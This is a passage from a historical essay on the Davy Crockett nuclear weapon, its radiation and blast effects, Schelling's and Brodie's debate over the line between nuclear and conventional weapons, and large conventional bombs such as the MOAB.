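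The value of λ can be calculated from doses in *How to Calculate Effects of Tactical Low-Yield Enhanced-Radiation and Fission Warheads*, a Los Alamos report (Sandmeier, Battat and Hansen, 1982). For a one-kiloton fission weapon that bursts 100 meters up, the report gives 16,000 rads at 475 meters and 50 rads at 1,310 meters. (A rad is a hundredth of a joule absorbed per kilogram. Unlike a rem, it is not weighted for biological harm, but the two are close enough for this purpose.) The dose falls by a factor of 320 between the two distances. Spreading accounts for a factor of 7.6, because the second distance is 2.76 times the first. Absorption must account for the remaining factor of 42 over 835 meters of air, which makes λ about 220 meters.

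With this value, a one-kiloton weapon delivers 500 rads at about 940 meters, and a 20-ton weapon does so at about 430 meters. The smaller weapon has a fiftieth of the yield but almost half the lethal radius. Moving from 940 to 430 meters raises the dose about fivefold because the explosion is closer, and another tenfold because there is 510 meters less air in the way. Together, these increases offset the fiftyfold cut in yield. The same cut would shrink the blast radius to 27 percent of its former length.

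The same calculation gives 1,370 meters for a 15-kiloton weapon. All three results are within about 12 percent of Sublette's, but the agreement means less for the smallest and largest yields because Sandmeier and colleagues covered only 0.5 to 10 kilotons. They also warned of large uncertainties, since weapons of the same design vary in yield, and terrain and weather affect what reaches a target.

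Their own figures show that the gap between the blast and radiation radii widens as yield falls, even within the range they covered. For a fission weapon bursting at 200 meters, lowering the yield from 10 kilotons to 1 reduces the 5-psi radius from 1,350 to 600 meters, but the radius of a 50-rad dose only from 1,760 to 1,350 meters.

The table somewhat overstates the Davy Crockett's blast because the rule assumes the best height of burst. For 20 tons that height is around 80 meters, but the round in Little Feller I exploded at about 6 meters. Sandmeier and colleagues put the 5 psi radius of a one-kiloton weapon at 690 meters for a burst at 300 meters and 550 meters for a burst at 100 meters. Scaled down to 20 tons, the lower burst gives a radius of about 150 meters, and its height is still well above that of the test. The reach of radiation therefore exceeded that of blast by more than the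 table shows. Bursts so close to the ground would also have produced local fallout, which no chemical bomb does.

### What the radiation would have done

Sublette's *Davy Crockett tactical nuclear weapon?* (1997), a reply in an online discussion, gives calculated radiation doses for a 20-ton explosion: 10,300 rem at 150 meters, 4,600 at 200 meters, 1,350 at 300 meters, 500 at 400 meters and 210 at 500 meters. The overpressure is 7 psi at 150 meters and 2.5 psi at 300 meters. Third-degree burns reach 90 meters, less than the 140 meters that his general rule gives. These figures show how steeply the dose rises close to the explosion, but they are not an independent check on the table, since Sublette produced both.

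Blast and radiation differed most in their effects on soldiers in the field. An overpressure of 7 psi would destroy or badly damage an ordinary house, but in open country it would mostly knock people down, and Sublette expected few serious injuries. Everyone at that distance would receive about seven times the dose that is always fatal. In a town, falling buildings would make the blast much deadlier, but their walls would stop some of the radiation.

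A tank protects its crew much better from blast than from radiation, so the crew might survive the blast in a working tank and still die of the radiation. Sandmeier and colleagues calculated that 15 centimeters of steel armor let through about 60 percent of the dose from a fission weapon. By Sublette's figures, a tank crew would receive 500 rem at about 350 meters, compared with 400 meters for people in the open.

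Soldiers who received a fatal dose of radiation would not necessarily die soon enough to matter in the battle. Sublette puts the dose that disables people immediately at about 5,000 rem, which a 20-ton explosion delivers only within about 200 meters. Even then, the victims may recover for a few hours before they collapse again and die. Soldiers 400 meters away might fight on for some time before they became too sick. The Davy Crockett would therefore have stopped an attack immediately over a much smaller area than the one in which it would eventually have killed the attackers.

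The Davy Crockett also endangered its own crew, which gave rise to a lasting belief that firing it was suicidal. Atomic Archive's *Davy Crockett* gives a minimum range of 1,000 feet (about 300 meters) for both launchers. An unprotected crew firing at that range would have received a fatal dose of about 1,350 rem. Matthew Seelinger, chief historian of the Army Historical Foundation, told the military news site Task & Purpose that the Army knew its crews had a significant chance of receiving a fatal dose unless they were well shielded.

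The danger depended mainly on the range. With λ at 220 meters, the prompt dose from 20 tons falls to about 7 rads at one kilometer and to a small fraction of a rad at two kilometers. A crew firing at the full range of either launcher was in little danger from prompt radiation, though the wind might still carry fallout back to them. The Army told crews to fire from behind a slope and lie face down with their heads and necks covered.

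### Yield per kilogram

A W54 with a yield of 20 tons released as much energy as 870 kilograms of TNT per kilogram of its own weight, or about 580 per kilogram of the complete round, which weighed about 34 kilograms. The Grand Slam weighed 10 tons and had a yield of 6.6 tons, equivalent to about two-thirds of a kilogram of TNT per kilogram of bomb. The W54 released about 1,300 times as much energy for its weight.

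This advantage is still far smaller than the one people often attribute to nuclear weapons. Lamb (2010) told students in *Effects of Nuclear Explosions* that even a simple fission device can release a million times more energy per kilogram than conventional explosives. The uranium or plutonium that splits releases even more than that per kilogram, but whole weapons of this kind release far less, because most of their weight does not split. The fission of little more than one gram releases as much energy as 20 tons of TNT, so nearly all of the W54's 23 kilograms released no nuclear energy. The Hiroshima bomb was also heavy and inefficient, but it produced the equivalent of more than 3,000 kilograms of TNT per kilogram of its weight.

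Small nuclear weapons therefore have a low yield for their weight compared with larger nuclear weapons, but a far higher one than chemical bombs. A soldier could carry the warhead of a Davy Crockett, while the equivalent 20 tons of TNT would have filled two B-29s. Matching the warhead's blast alone would have taken about 10 tons. Conventional weapons that matched the smallest nuclear weapons in yield were never as light, and weight was what mattered to infantry.

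### Whether nuclear weapons had become smaller than conventional ones

The American economist Thomas Schelling, who defended the line between nuclear and conventional weapons as a useful convention, argued that by 1960 designers could make nuclear weapons with smaller yields than the largest conventional explosives. Whether this is true depends on what counts as a conventional explosive and on whether the weapons are compared by yield or by blast.

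Schelling's claim was very nearly true of the yields of single bombs. The T-12, the largest American conventional bomb of the time, yielded about half a ton less than the smaller version of the Davy Crockett, a difference well within the uncertainty of such figures. It had about half the yield of the larger version. Neither version was in service in 1960, but Schelling's claim was about what designers could make, and the Army had already approved the design.

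Measured by blast, the claim was true of the smaller, 10-ton Davy Crockett. If half of its energy went into blast, it had roughly half the blast of the T-12 and less than the Grand Slam. Sublette puts the share at 60 percent, partly because he leaves out the energy fallout releases later. On his figure, the 10-ton version still had less blast than the Grand Slam, but the 20-ton version had slightly more than the T-12.

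If massed conventional explosives count, the claim had been true by a wide margin for decades. The Halifax explosion of 1917 and the demolition on Heligoland in 1947 each had about 150 times the yield of a 20-ton Davy Crockett. Neither was a usable weapon, but explosions of that size were enough to support Schelling's point that large yields were no longer unique to nuclear weapons.

The claim would be false if it covered all the effects of these weapons. The T-12 gave off no neutrons or gamma rays, and a person in the open 400 meters away was in little danger from its blast. At the same distance from a 20-ton nuclear explosion, the radiation dose alone would kill about half of those exposed. Nuclear and conventional weapons had come to overlap in blast, but the smallest nuclear weapons killed mainly by radiation.

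### Why the Army gave up the Davy Crockett

The Army removed the Davy Crockett's nuclear rounds from West Germany in August 1967, and the last of them left service in 1971. Los Alamos Scientific Laboratory's *Proceedings of the Tactical Nuclear Weapons Symposium* (1969) records the best-known explanation, which comes from a classified meeting at Los Alamos in September 1969. Colonel James Page, from US Army headquarters in Europe, had just presented a study concluding that a successful tactical nuclear war in Central Europe would take about 12,000 nuclear weapons. The Army had thousands fewer than it wanted for its cannon. Representative Chet Holifield asked why, in that case, it had scrapped a weapon that two men could operate from a jeep.

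Page could not answer, but Brigadier General Alvin Cowan of the 3rd Armored Division offered two reasons. He said the Davy Crockett was hard to control because it was essentially a weapon for a platoon, a unit of a few dozen soldiers, and there was apparently "great fear that some sergeant would start a nuclear war." He also said that keeping it in the field took more of the Army's resources than it was worth. Cowan praised the design, thought it had come a little ahead of its time, and regretted that the Army had not managed to fit it into its system of command.

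Cowan was speaking from memory, and his use of "apparently" suggests he was reporting what others had feared. The remark is still good evidence of how officers thought, because he made it to specialists at a closed meeting and none of them disputed it in the discussion that followed.

The weapon's short range made its use hard to control. Tanks moving at 20 kilometers an hour would cover the 4 kilometers in front of an M29 in twelve minutes. Reinhardt described war games in which permission to use nuclear weapons took days to reach a commander in the field. A Davy Crockett crew that had to wait for permission would probably have lost its target or its position, so the weapon was useful only if the Army gave permission in advance or let junior leaders decide.

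A similar difficulty had already come up in West Germany, where Franz Josef Strauss, the defense minister until 1962, wanted the United States to supply Davy Crocketts to German brigades. He argued that one round could replace 40 or 50 salvos from all the guns of a division, which would free money and soldiers for other uses. American commanders in NATO opposed him because an army that replaced conventional guns with nuclear ones would almost have to use the nuclear ones in any war.

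Poor accuracy is a less convincing reason for the retirement. *Atomic Audit*, a book that grew out of the Brookings project, reported that the Davy Crockett was highly inaccurate, but according to Army documents, half the rounds would land within 50 meters of the target. If that is right, a typical miss would have made little difference to a weapon with a lethal radius of 400 meters, though it could have mattered against tanks that the crew needed to stop immediately.

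None of Cowan's reasons concerned excessive destruction. In fact, Page told the same meeting that his planners tried to use the lowest yield they could, and if necessary two small weapons instead of a large one, because they expected to fight among towns and factories. Officers worried about the sergeant because firing his 20-ton weapon would count as starting a nuclear war. Seelinger similarly told Task & Purpose that any use of a weapon like the Davy Crockett would probably have led to a full nuclear war.

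Low rank and small crews cannot be the whole explanation either, because the Army kept the SADM, which one soldier could carry, for another eighteen years. But specially trained teams handled the SADM and would have placed it at a target chosen in advance. The Army had issued the Davy Crockett to ordinary infantry and tank battalions along the border, whose crews would have had to pick targets in the middle of a battle.

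## The dispute over treating small nuclear weapons as ordinary, 1953–1966

Since before the Davy Crockett existed, American leaders had been trying to end the assumption that any nuclear shot, however small, meant nuclear war. When Dwight Eisenhower became president in January 1953, truce talks in the Korean War had stalled. On 11 February his National Security Council discussed Kaesong, a town that the two sides had agreed not to attack because of the talks. According to the U.S. State Department's published record, Eisenhower thought the area was a good target for tactical atomic weapons. His secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, said the Soviet Union had succeeded in setting atomic weapons apart from all others, and he thought the United States should try to break down "this false distinction."

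*An Astonishing Sixty Years*, Schelling's Nobel lecture (2005), traces the dispute, drawing on a history by McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson. In October 1953 Dulles said that the government must somehow "remove the taboo from the use of these weapons." (The political scientist Nina Tannenwald later made the idea of a taboo central to her explanation of why nobody used them.) A few weeks afterward Eisenhower approved a statement of basic national security policy under which the United States would, in a war, consider nuclear weapons "as available for use as other munitions."

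In December 1953, Dulles met America's closest allies, Britain and France, in Bermuda. According to the U.S. State Department, he told the National Security Council that both had shown "very stubborn resistance" to any automatic use of atomic weapons, even if the Communists restarted the war in Korea. The Americans still told a closed NATO meeting the following spring that nuclear weapons had in fact become conventional.

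Eisenhower made the best-known statement in March 1955, while Communist China was threatening Quemoy, an island just off its coast that Taiwan's Nationalist government held. Answering a question, he said he saw no reason not to use nuclear weapons on strictly military targets "just exactly as you would use a bullet or anything else."

Bundy read this as an exhortation rather than a decision, and Schelling agreed. The wording supports them. Dulles would not have needed to remove a taboo that nobody felt bound by, and there would be no need to announce that ordinary weapons such as bullets were available for use.

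### The case for judging weapons by what they do

These statements rested on a serious argument. Governments restrain weapons because of the harm they do, and some nuclear weapons do much less harm than conventional attacks that governments permit. A government that forbids those weapons while permitting such attacks has therefore lost sight of its own reason for restraint.

The figures support this argument. An air force that repeated the Tokyo raid of March 1945 would break no rule on nuclear weapons. A Davy Crockett round with a 20-ton yield would give people in the open a lethal dose of radiation over about an eightieth of the area that the raid burned. Radiation does not justify the distinction between nuclear and conventional weapons, because someone who judges weapons by their effects can add the deaths from radiation to those from blast and heat, and the total would still be far below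 Tokyo's.

In some places there would be no civilians to harm. Schelling himself raised these hard cases: a modest nuclear depth charge against a submarine far out at sea, nuclear mines that bring down a mountainside in front of advancing tanks, and nuclear coastal guns against an invasion fleet. Refusing to use such weapons can also do harm. A commander who may not fire one small nuclear weapon at a bridge may have to send hundreds of bombers, whose stray bombs fall on people living nearby, or else lose the battle.

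In *Arms and Influence*, Schelling (1966) gave a dismissive but fair summary of the argument for treating small nuclear weapons as ordinary. He wrote that people who thought the distinction between nuclear and conventional weapons foolish saw no rational basis for sorting explosions by "their internal chemistry." The book's discussion of limited war appears at length in Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026).

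Specialists disagreed about whether nuclear weapons differed in kind from others or were, in the words of a 1966 U.S. Naval Institute survey of the debate, "primarily a more efficient packaging of destructive energy." The Institute found that pacifists, who rejected all nuclear weapons, barely distinguished between them by yield, because they mainly pictured bombs of many megatons. A Davy Crockett round had a hundred-thousandth of the yield of a two-megaton bomb, so warnings about the end of civilization did not obviously apply to it.

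### How enemies find limits without talking

Schelling answered the argument in "Nuclear Weapons and Limited War," a 1959 paper for the RAND Corporation, a research institute that did much of its work for the Air Force. The paper is an appendix to his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980), first published in 1960. He agreed with his opponents that small nuclear weapons had left little, if any, physical basis for treating nuclear weapons as peculiarly different in a limited war. He could have objected that the smallest nuclear weapons killed mainly by radiation, but his reply did not depend on a physical difference.

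Schelling rejected the next step, from "no physical difference" to "no difference that matters." He wanted to know what makes wars stop short of the worst that both sides could do, which a government cannot learn from a study of how much damage a weapon does.

Schelling pointed out that many of the limits that hold in war have no physical basis. The land a hundred miles north of the Soviet border with Iran is much like the land a hundred miles south of it, yet an army that crossed the border would change the war. He argued that the comparison with nuclear weapons holds even if only borders are legal facts, because no authority forces a government at war to treat a small crossing as a major event. Armies stay behind a border because they fear the enemy's response. The enemy responds strongly because accepting a small crossing would mean accepting that its territory was open to attack.

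The Korean War had several such limits. The United States did not bomb across the Yalu River into China and did not use nuclear weapons. The other side did not bomb the port of Pusan or the American bases in Japan. Schelling said in his lecture that Chinese pilots flying from Manchuria touched their wheels down on North Korean airstrips on the way to their targets so that their attacks would count as coming from North Korea.

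The two sides had not negotiated these rules. To find out how people reach such understandings, Schelling gave puzzles to a sample he admitted was unscientific. When he offered people a prize for naming the same side of a coin as a partner they could not talk to, 36 of 42 chose heads. When he told them to meet a stranger in New York City without arranging a place or time, a majority chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Schelling called such answers focal points, meaning outcomes that people settle on without agreement because each expects the others to find them obvious.

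Focal points helped players coordinate even when they favored one player. In one version, if both players chose heads, the first received $3 and the second $2. If both chose tails, the sums were reversed. Of the 22 second players, 15 still chose heads, because they expected their partners to choose it and a mismatch paid nothing.

In the puzzle most like a war, two players each commanded an army on the same map. Both wanted as much ground as possible, but their armies would fight if the lines they chose overlapped or left much of a gap. A river ran across the map, and 28 people drew their lines exactly along it, while 15 others drew 14 different lines.

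The groups were small, the players had a good deal in common, and they risked only imaginary prizes. The games show that people can coordinate without communicating, but they are poor evidence that governments at war will do so. Schelling similarly thought that the analysis gave little idea of how likely a tacit agreement was, and that its use was to show where to look for the terms.

### Why "none" stands out

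Schelling concluded from the puzzles that a tacit limit has to differ in kind from the alternatives. He gave the example of a bargainer who has demanded 60 percent. The bargainer can retreat to 50 and hold there, because an even split is an obvious place to stop. If he retreats to 49, the other party will assume that he will keep retreating, because 49 differs from 48 only in degree.

Nuclear yields form a scale with no natural breaks, so an army that accepted a 10-ton weapon could give no clear reason to refuse a 20-ton one. Both sides of the dispute could therefore cite the small weapons in support. Dulles thought they made a ban on all nuclear weapons harder to justify. Schelling thought they filled the gaps where people might otherwise have drawn a line, so the only clear limit left was to use no nuclear weapons at all.

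Schelling proposed a test in which several people separately write down a limit on nuclear weapons, in terms of size, target, frequency, warning or anything else. They win a prize only if all the limits are the same. He predicted that people who wrote "no nuclear weapons" or some other simple rule would match others, and that those who wrote anything elaborate would match few or none. He reported no results, and he acknowledged that a rule people could agree on in the test might still fail in a war.

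Round numbers pose a problem for the argument, because Schelling himself found that people converge on them. He asked people to name any sum of money, which they would receive if everyone named the same one, and nearly all of them chose a power of ten. People might settle on a limit of one kiloton in the same way. But one kiloton is round only if yields are measured in tons of TNT, and ten kilotons is just as round.

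Some alternatives to using no nuclear weapons are also differences of kind. One is "only at sea." Schelling himself treated the water's edge as an unusually clear boundary when he explained why the front between the two Chinese governments had settled in the Taiwan Strait. He would have to answer that there are several such rules, including "only on one's own soil" and "only against soldiers," and that each has something to recommend it, so the two sides could not count on choosing the same one. Similarly, a couple who lose each other in a department store cannot meet at the lost-and-found if the store has several. "None" has only one close rival in simplicity, which is no limit at all, and if both sides gave up "none," they might well settle on no limit.

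Schelling accepted that the only limit obvious enough for both sides to settle on might put one of them at a disadvantage. The rule "no nuclear weapons" suited the Soviet Union, with its large reserves of soldiers, better than the United States, and Dulles disliked it partly for that reason.

### What happens to a limit of 5 kilotons

An example shows how a limit of some number of kilotons differs from a limit of zero. Suppose that two countries, North and South, are at war and cannot talk, but both expect that neither will fire a nuclear weapon above 5 kilotons. Each is willing to use yields as large as it believes the other has used. Each has to estimate the other's yields from a distance, and its estimate may be half or double the true figure, which is realistic because Fermi's estimate at the Trinity test was off by about as much.

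North fires a weapon of exactly 5 kilotons. South mistakes its yield for 10 kilotons, concludes that the limit must be 10, and fires a 10-kiloton weapon in reply. The table shows the rest of the exchange.

| Shot | Fired by | True yield | Enemy's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | North | 5 kilotons | 10 kilotons |
| 2 | South | 10 kilotons | 20 kilotons |
| 3 | North | 20 kilotons | 40 kilotons |
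| 4 | South | 40 kilotons | 80 kilotons |

The first shot yields 5 kilotons, and each later shot yields twice as much as the one before. The third equals the Nagasaki bomb in yield and the ninth passes a megaton, although neither country ever meant to exceed what the other had done.

This is the worst case, because every error is an overestimate. But the errors would not cancel even if each shot were equally likely to look twice or half its true size. If each side always fired the largest yield it believed the other had used, a country that thought it had seen 10 kilotons would not go back to 5 when the next shot looked smaller. On average, the highest yield that either side considered allowed would double about once every three shots and pass a megaton after about two dozen.

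South could try to prevent this by giving North the benefit of the doubt. A shot within the 5-kiloton limit can look like 10, so South would ignore anything that looked like 10 or less. But a 20-kiloton shot can also look like 10, so South would in effect have raised the limit to as much as four times the original, and North might notice. The two countries could instead stay at 2.5 kilotons, so that no shot looked larger than 5. They would then need a second unspoken agreement, on the size of the safety margin.

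A limit of zero nuclear weapons avoids this problem. If North fires no nuclear weapon, a mistake about size cannot make South think that it has. If North fires one, South knows that the limit is broken whether it estimates the yield at 10 tons or 40.

The example favors zero partly because of the assumption that the two countries misjudge only the size of explosions, never whether they are nuclear. If South mistook a very large conventional explosion for a nuclear one, zero would fail too. Fission products in the air would usually show whether the explosion was nuclear, but collecting and analyzing them takes time, and a government that believed it was under nuclear attack might not wait.

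### The parallel with poison gas

Schelling's main historical parallel was poison gas. The powers fighting in Europe in the Second World War had it but did not use it against each other in battle. Japan did use it in China, whose army could not retaliate with gas. The warring governments could have looked for a partial rule, such as allowing gas only against soldiers, only by the defending side, or only after a warning. Some of these rules might have made sense, and Schelling thought many would have been fairer. But unlike a rule of "no gas", each would have left the enemy to guess where, how much and in what circumstances gas would be used.

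The European powers had signed the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which banned the use of gas in war. Schelling did not think the protocol explained their restraint, since some of them freely broke other promises. In the passages that Isegoria reproduces, he described it as an agreement that each side could choose to keep, knowing that the enemy would retaliate in kind for any breach.

The 1939 promises not to bomb civilians broke down in small steps, but there was no gradual route from high explosive to mustard gas. This contrast fits Schelling's theory well.

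In his lecture, Schelling applied Eisenhower's remark about bullets to gas. If soldiers should treat any weapon like a bullet when the target is military, they should treat gas that way too. Yet as far as anyone knows, Eisenhower, who commanded the Allied armies in western Europe, never proposed using gas.

The non-use of gas is weaker evidence than it looks, because armies gave up little by not using it. Gas depended on the wind, masks protected well against it, and high explosive was usually a better use of the space available for shells. Nuclear weapons could do things on a battlefield that no other weapon could, so the temptation to break the rule was greater.

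### A distinction that people make real by sharing it

In *Arms and Influence*, Schelling asked why a one-kiloton nuclear bomb should be so different from the same yield of high explosive dropped in a single attack. He answered, "It is. Everybody knows the difference."

This follows from Schelling's account of limits, though it sounds like a refusal to argue. A limit works because each side expects the other to observe it and to react if it is broken. Those expectations are real even if the physical distinction behind them has since become less clear, and a general who ignores them will misjudge what his enemy does next. Schelling noted that "conventional" can mean ordinary, but can also describe something that exists by convention, as if people had agreed to it, and nuclear weapons were unconventional in both senses.

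He gave the same answer to people who asked why nobody banned bows and arrows, which also kill and maim. Armies expected each other to use bows and arrows whenever it helped, but by the late 1950s armies expected that nuclear weapons might stay unused even where they would give an advantage. That expectation grew stronger. Reinhardt observed in 1964 that Hiroshima's psychological impact had increased over the years, whereas attention to other new weapons had usually faded.

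The argument does not depend on thinking nuclear weapons immoral. A commander who found them no more horrifying than napalm would still have reason to hold back if he expected the enemy to abandon all restraint after the first nuclear shot. If both sides expect a war to escalate rapidly after the first nuclear explosion, that belief could also help cause the escalation, because each may hurry to strike harder when the explosion comes.

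Schelling thought that a government using a nuclear weapon in a small war would be fighting over both the original dispute and the precedent set by using the weapon. If the United States fired one to defend Quemoy, the precedent would soon matter more than the fate of the island. In considering a nuclear reply, China and the Soviet Union would care less about its effect on the invasion than about refusing a submissive role in every later crisis. He compared the situation to a boy pulling a switchblade on his teacher, who then has to deal with the knife, whatever they had been arguing about.

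### Brodie's objection

Bernard Brodie, another strategist at RAND, thought this reasoning gave far too much weight to the line itself. In *Escalation and the Nuclear Option*, Brodie (1965) argued that wars grow because of what the enemy wants and fears, and that a government should decide whether to use nuclear weapons by judging those intentions, rather than automatically because of "some barrier crossed." He believed governments could usually make the important judgments, such as whether an attack was a cautious probe or a determined invasion.

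In the memorandum, Brodie argued against what he called the firebreak theory, which held that strictly observing the line between conventional and nuclear weapons was the only practicable way to prevent escalation. The theory's supporters wanted NATO to build large conventional forces and to go on fighting with them even at high levels of violence. Brodie thought it dangerous to let the violence mount that far. He also objected that the theory depended on the Soviet Union believing in the firebreak too.

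Many people who strongly wanted to avoid any use of nuclear weapons also claimed that using one would set off uncontrolled escalation. Brodie argued that their wish was not evidence for this prediction, which he thought rested entirely on intuition. Fear of nuclear weapons might even limit escalation, because a government that dreaded them would be less likely to fire back automatically, even after the enemy had used one. A small nuclear weapon could then shock an attacker into stopping, and Brodie thought its use or threatened use was at least as likely to check a war as to expand it.

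Brodie drew much of his confidence from Soviet caution over Berlin and from the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when Moscow quickly withdrew its missiles. Soviet leaders avoided a fight with the United States in both cases, but no nuclear weapon was exploded in either, so they provide little evidence of what those leaders would have done after one was. Brodie also relied on American nuclear superiority, which he thought would make the Soviet Union less willing to escalate, so his advice depended on that superiority lasting.

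Later evidence bears on Brodie's doubt that the Soviets would cooperate. Soviet officials spent the 1960s denying that a war in Europe could stay non-nuclear, which seemed to support him. But Schelling noted in his lecture that the Soviet Union also spent heavily in those years on aircraft that could deliver conventional bombs in Europe. That money would have been wasted if every war there was bound to go nuclear. Schelling concluded that Soviet planners had tacitly accepted the firebreak. They may only have been preparing for a non-nuclear phase before a nuclear one, but even that implies that they saw a line between the two.

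Schelling and Brodie both thought that escalation depends on what each side believes the other intends. They disagreed about how a government under attack would judge the attacker's intentions, and no war has tested either view. Schelling doubted that it could work them out from the military facts alone, and thought it would look at which lines the attacker had crossed and which it had not. Brodie expected leaders to recognize the attacker's purpose even if it had crossed such a line.

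### How the line could wear away

Schelling conceded in his lecture that thresholds of this kind "are often susceptible to undermining." An official who disliked the taboo could break it when little was at stake, so that it would no longer be an obstacle when the stakes were high. Bundy suspected a similar motive in 1954, when Dulles and Admiral Arthur Radford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, discussed using atomic bombs to save the French garrison under siege at Dien Bien Phu in Vietnam. He suspected that they also wanted to make atomic weapons more acceptable to the world.

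In 1959 Schelling explained how a government might get people to treat nuclear weapons as ordinary. It could use "nuclear dynamite" to dig canals and harbors, especially in poor countries, until people grew accustomed to nuclear explosions. It could also train friendly troops with real nuclear explosions. A government that wanted to strengthen the distinction between nuclear and conventional weapons could negotiate a halt to nuclear tests, and even long discussion of a halt would help. In *Arms and Influence* he added that if the United States had wanted to be free to use nuclear weapons later, it would have had a strong case for using them in Korea even without a military need.

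A limit of zero nuclear use doesn't depend on judging the size of an explosion correctly, but exceptions can still weaken it. Someone who uses a nuclear explosive to dig a harbor can class it as a tool rather than a weapon, whatever its yield. A nuclear depth charge used far out at sea could also be put in a separate category.

The focal-point argument does not settle whether a government should defend the line between conventional and nuclear weapons, and in 1959 Schelling left that question open. He told supporters of nuclear use only that they had to recognize the distinction, even if their aim was to weaken it. By 2005 he was calling the tradition of non-use an asset to be treasured.

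He also became less sure what a single breach of the tradition would do. In 1959 he wrote that breaking it would substantially discredit the limit "for all time." In 2005 he wrote that nobody knows whether the tradition could have recovered if President Truman had used nuclear weapons in Korea. The horror might have strengthened the taboo, or the weapons might have come to seem merely effective. His own comparison with poison gas suggests that the earlier view was too strong, since armies used gas on a huge scale in the First World War and most of them did without it in the Second.

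### Johnson's nineteen years

Official American policy moved away from Dulles's position in the early 1960s. In 1962 Robert McNamara, secretary of defense under Kennedy and Johnson, began pressing NATO to build up its conventional forces so that it would depend less on nuclear weapons. By then, critics such as Brodie were partly arguing against their own government.

President Lyndon Johnson expressed the new attitude in a Labor Day speech in Detroit in September 1964. His opponent in that year's election, Senator Barry Goldwater, wanted NATO's commander to have authority to use small nuclear weapons. "There is no such thing as a conventional nuclear weapon," Johnson said. For "19 peril-filled years" no nation had used a nuclear weapon against another, and to do so now would be "a political decision of the highest order." In a preface written in 2008, Schelling misremembered the statement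 as a reply to a question about Vietnam at a press conference.

Johnson made no exception for small yields and did not mention what the weapons could do on a battlefield. American infantry in West Germany still had Davy Crocketts when he spoke. Schelling was struck most by the nineteen years without nuclear use, which Johnson described as something the nuclear powers had built up together and could lose. Schelling could not remember anyone in Washington worrying about such a tradition when Truman was deciding what to do in Korea, but by the time Johnson spoke, the years without use had become a reason not to use the weapons.

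## Conventional weapons that approach nuclear yields, 1970–2026

The United States retired the Davy Crockett in 1971, but engineers kept building conventional weapons of about the same power. Some governments have publicly claimed that their newest bombs and missiles can achieve the same effects as a nuclear weapon.

### How a fuel-air explosive works

An ordinary high explosive carries its own oxygen. TNT holds carbon and oxygen in the same molecule, so it can explode underwater or inside a sealed steel case, but the oxygen takes up weight that could have been fuel. A fuel-air explosive carries only fuel and takes its oxygen from the surrounding air. A small charge bursts the container at a set height and spreads the fuel as a cloud of droplets. Once the droplets have mixed with the air, a second charge detonates the cloud. The United States developed these weapons for the Vietnam War, mostly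 at the Navy's laboratory at China Lake, California, and Soviet scientists soon built their own.

Ethylene oxide, a common fuel, releases about 28 megajoules per kilogram when it burns, nearly seven times as much as TNT. Each kilogram takes about 1.8 kilograms of oxygen from the air. Real weapons gain much less, because the casing adds weight and some of the fuel burns too late to strengthen the blast. The thermobaric warhead of Russia's S-13DF rocket weighs 32 kilograms and is equivalent to about 40 kilograms of TNT.

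A fuel-air explosive produces a lower peak pressure than TNT because its energy comes from a wide cloud instead of a compact block. The pressure reaches roughly 20 times that of the atmosphere inside a detonating cloud, compared with about 200,000 times inside detonating TNT. Twenty atmospheres is still about 60 times the overpressure that wrecks a wooden house, so the lower peak means less energy is wasted at the center. The burning gas also fills a large volume and takes longer to expand, so the pressure lasts longer, as it does in a nuclear blast.

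A thermobaric weapon usually needs only one explosive charge, which scatters powdered metal or another fuel that burns as it mixes with the air. Both types are deadliest in bunkers, tunnels and buildings, where the cloud flows around corners and the walls reflect the blast. Survivors at the edge may have burst eardrums and ruptured lungs. Both types work poorly in bad weather or at high altitude, and neither works underwater.

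Armies mostly use thermobaric weapons in small sizes. Russia's TOS-1 launcher fires 24 rockets that together cover 200 by 400 meters, nearly two-thirds of the area that a Davy Crockett nuclear warhead with a yield of 20 tons of TNT would have exposed to severe blast.

### The MOAB and the "Father of All Bombs"

The United States first dropped the 15,000-pound BLU-82 in Vietnam in 1970 to clear helicopter landing zones in forest. Its filling of ammonium nitrate and aluminum carried its own oxygen, so it was not a fuel-air bomb, though people often describe it as one. The Air Force dropped it again in Afghanistan in 2001, mainly to frighten the Taliban, and its success there led to the MOAB.

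The Air Force Research Laboratory first tested the MOAB in March 2003, days before the invasion of Iraq. The bomb weighs 9.9 metric tons, of which about 8.5 are H-6, a mixture of TNT, RDX and aluminum, and it is not a fuel-air weapon. Its thin aluminum case leaves most of the weight for explosive, and it yields about 11 tons of TNT. The T-12 of 1949 yielded about 9.4 tons, so the yield of the largest American conventional bomb rose by only about a sixth in more than fifty years.

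The United States dropped the only MOAB used in war on 13 April 2017, on an Islamic State tunnel complex in Achin District, eastern Afghanistan. Afghan officials first reported 36 militants killed. Two days later an army spokesman raised the figure to 94, including four commanders, and said there was no sign of civilian casualties. A member of parliament from the province said local people had told him that the explosion killed a teacher and his young son. The Islamic State denied losing anyone. The death toll remains uncertain because these accounts are secondhand or come from the warring parties.

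Ordinary bombing raids exceeded the MOAB in total explosive power long before it was built. In Vietnam, a typical mission by six B-52 bombers dropped 168 tons of bombs on a strip 1.5 miles long and half a mile wide, with the explosive force of 10 to 17 MOABs, or five to nine times the yield of the larger Davy Crockett. The Air Force flew well over 10,000 such missions.

In September 2007, Russia tested the "Father of All Bombs," which it said was four times as powerful as the MOAB. The bomb supposedly held about 7 metric tons of a new explosive and had a yield of 44 tons of TNT. General Aleksandr Rukshin, deputy chief of the General Staff, said it was smaller than the MOAB but much deadlier because the center of the explosion was twice as hot.

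Analysts disagreed about the claim. The official film never showed the bomb and the bomber that supposedly dropped it in the same shot, and some viewers thought the bomb had come from the back of a slow cargo plane. Tom Burky of the research institute Battelle said it was unclear what kind of weapon the Russians had tested. John Pike of GlobalSecurity, a research group, believed the yield was roughly as claimed but doubted that the weapon was new.

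Given the chemistry, 44 tons looks like an upper limit. To reach that yield, 7 metric tons of filling would have to release about 26 megajoules per kilogram. The reported ingredients include ethylene oxide and powdered aluminum, which release about 28 and 31 megajoules per kilogram if they burn completely. At least 85 percent of the possible energy would therefore have to reach the blast, a far higher share than in weapons such as the S-13DF. The usual figure for the bomb's total weight is 7.1 metric tons, which leaves almost nothing for a casing. If half the possible energy reached the blast, the yield would be closer to 25 tons.

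The table uses cube-root scaling to compare these bombs with a 20-ton nuclear weapon, whose blast equals that of 10 tons of TNT if half its energy goes into blast. It starts from the blast and radiation radii given earlier for the Davy Crockett and assumes that every weapon bursts at the best height.

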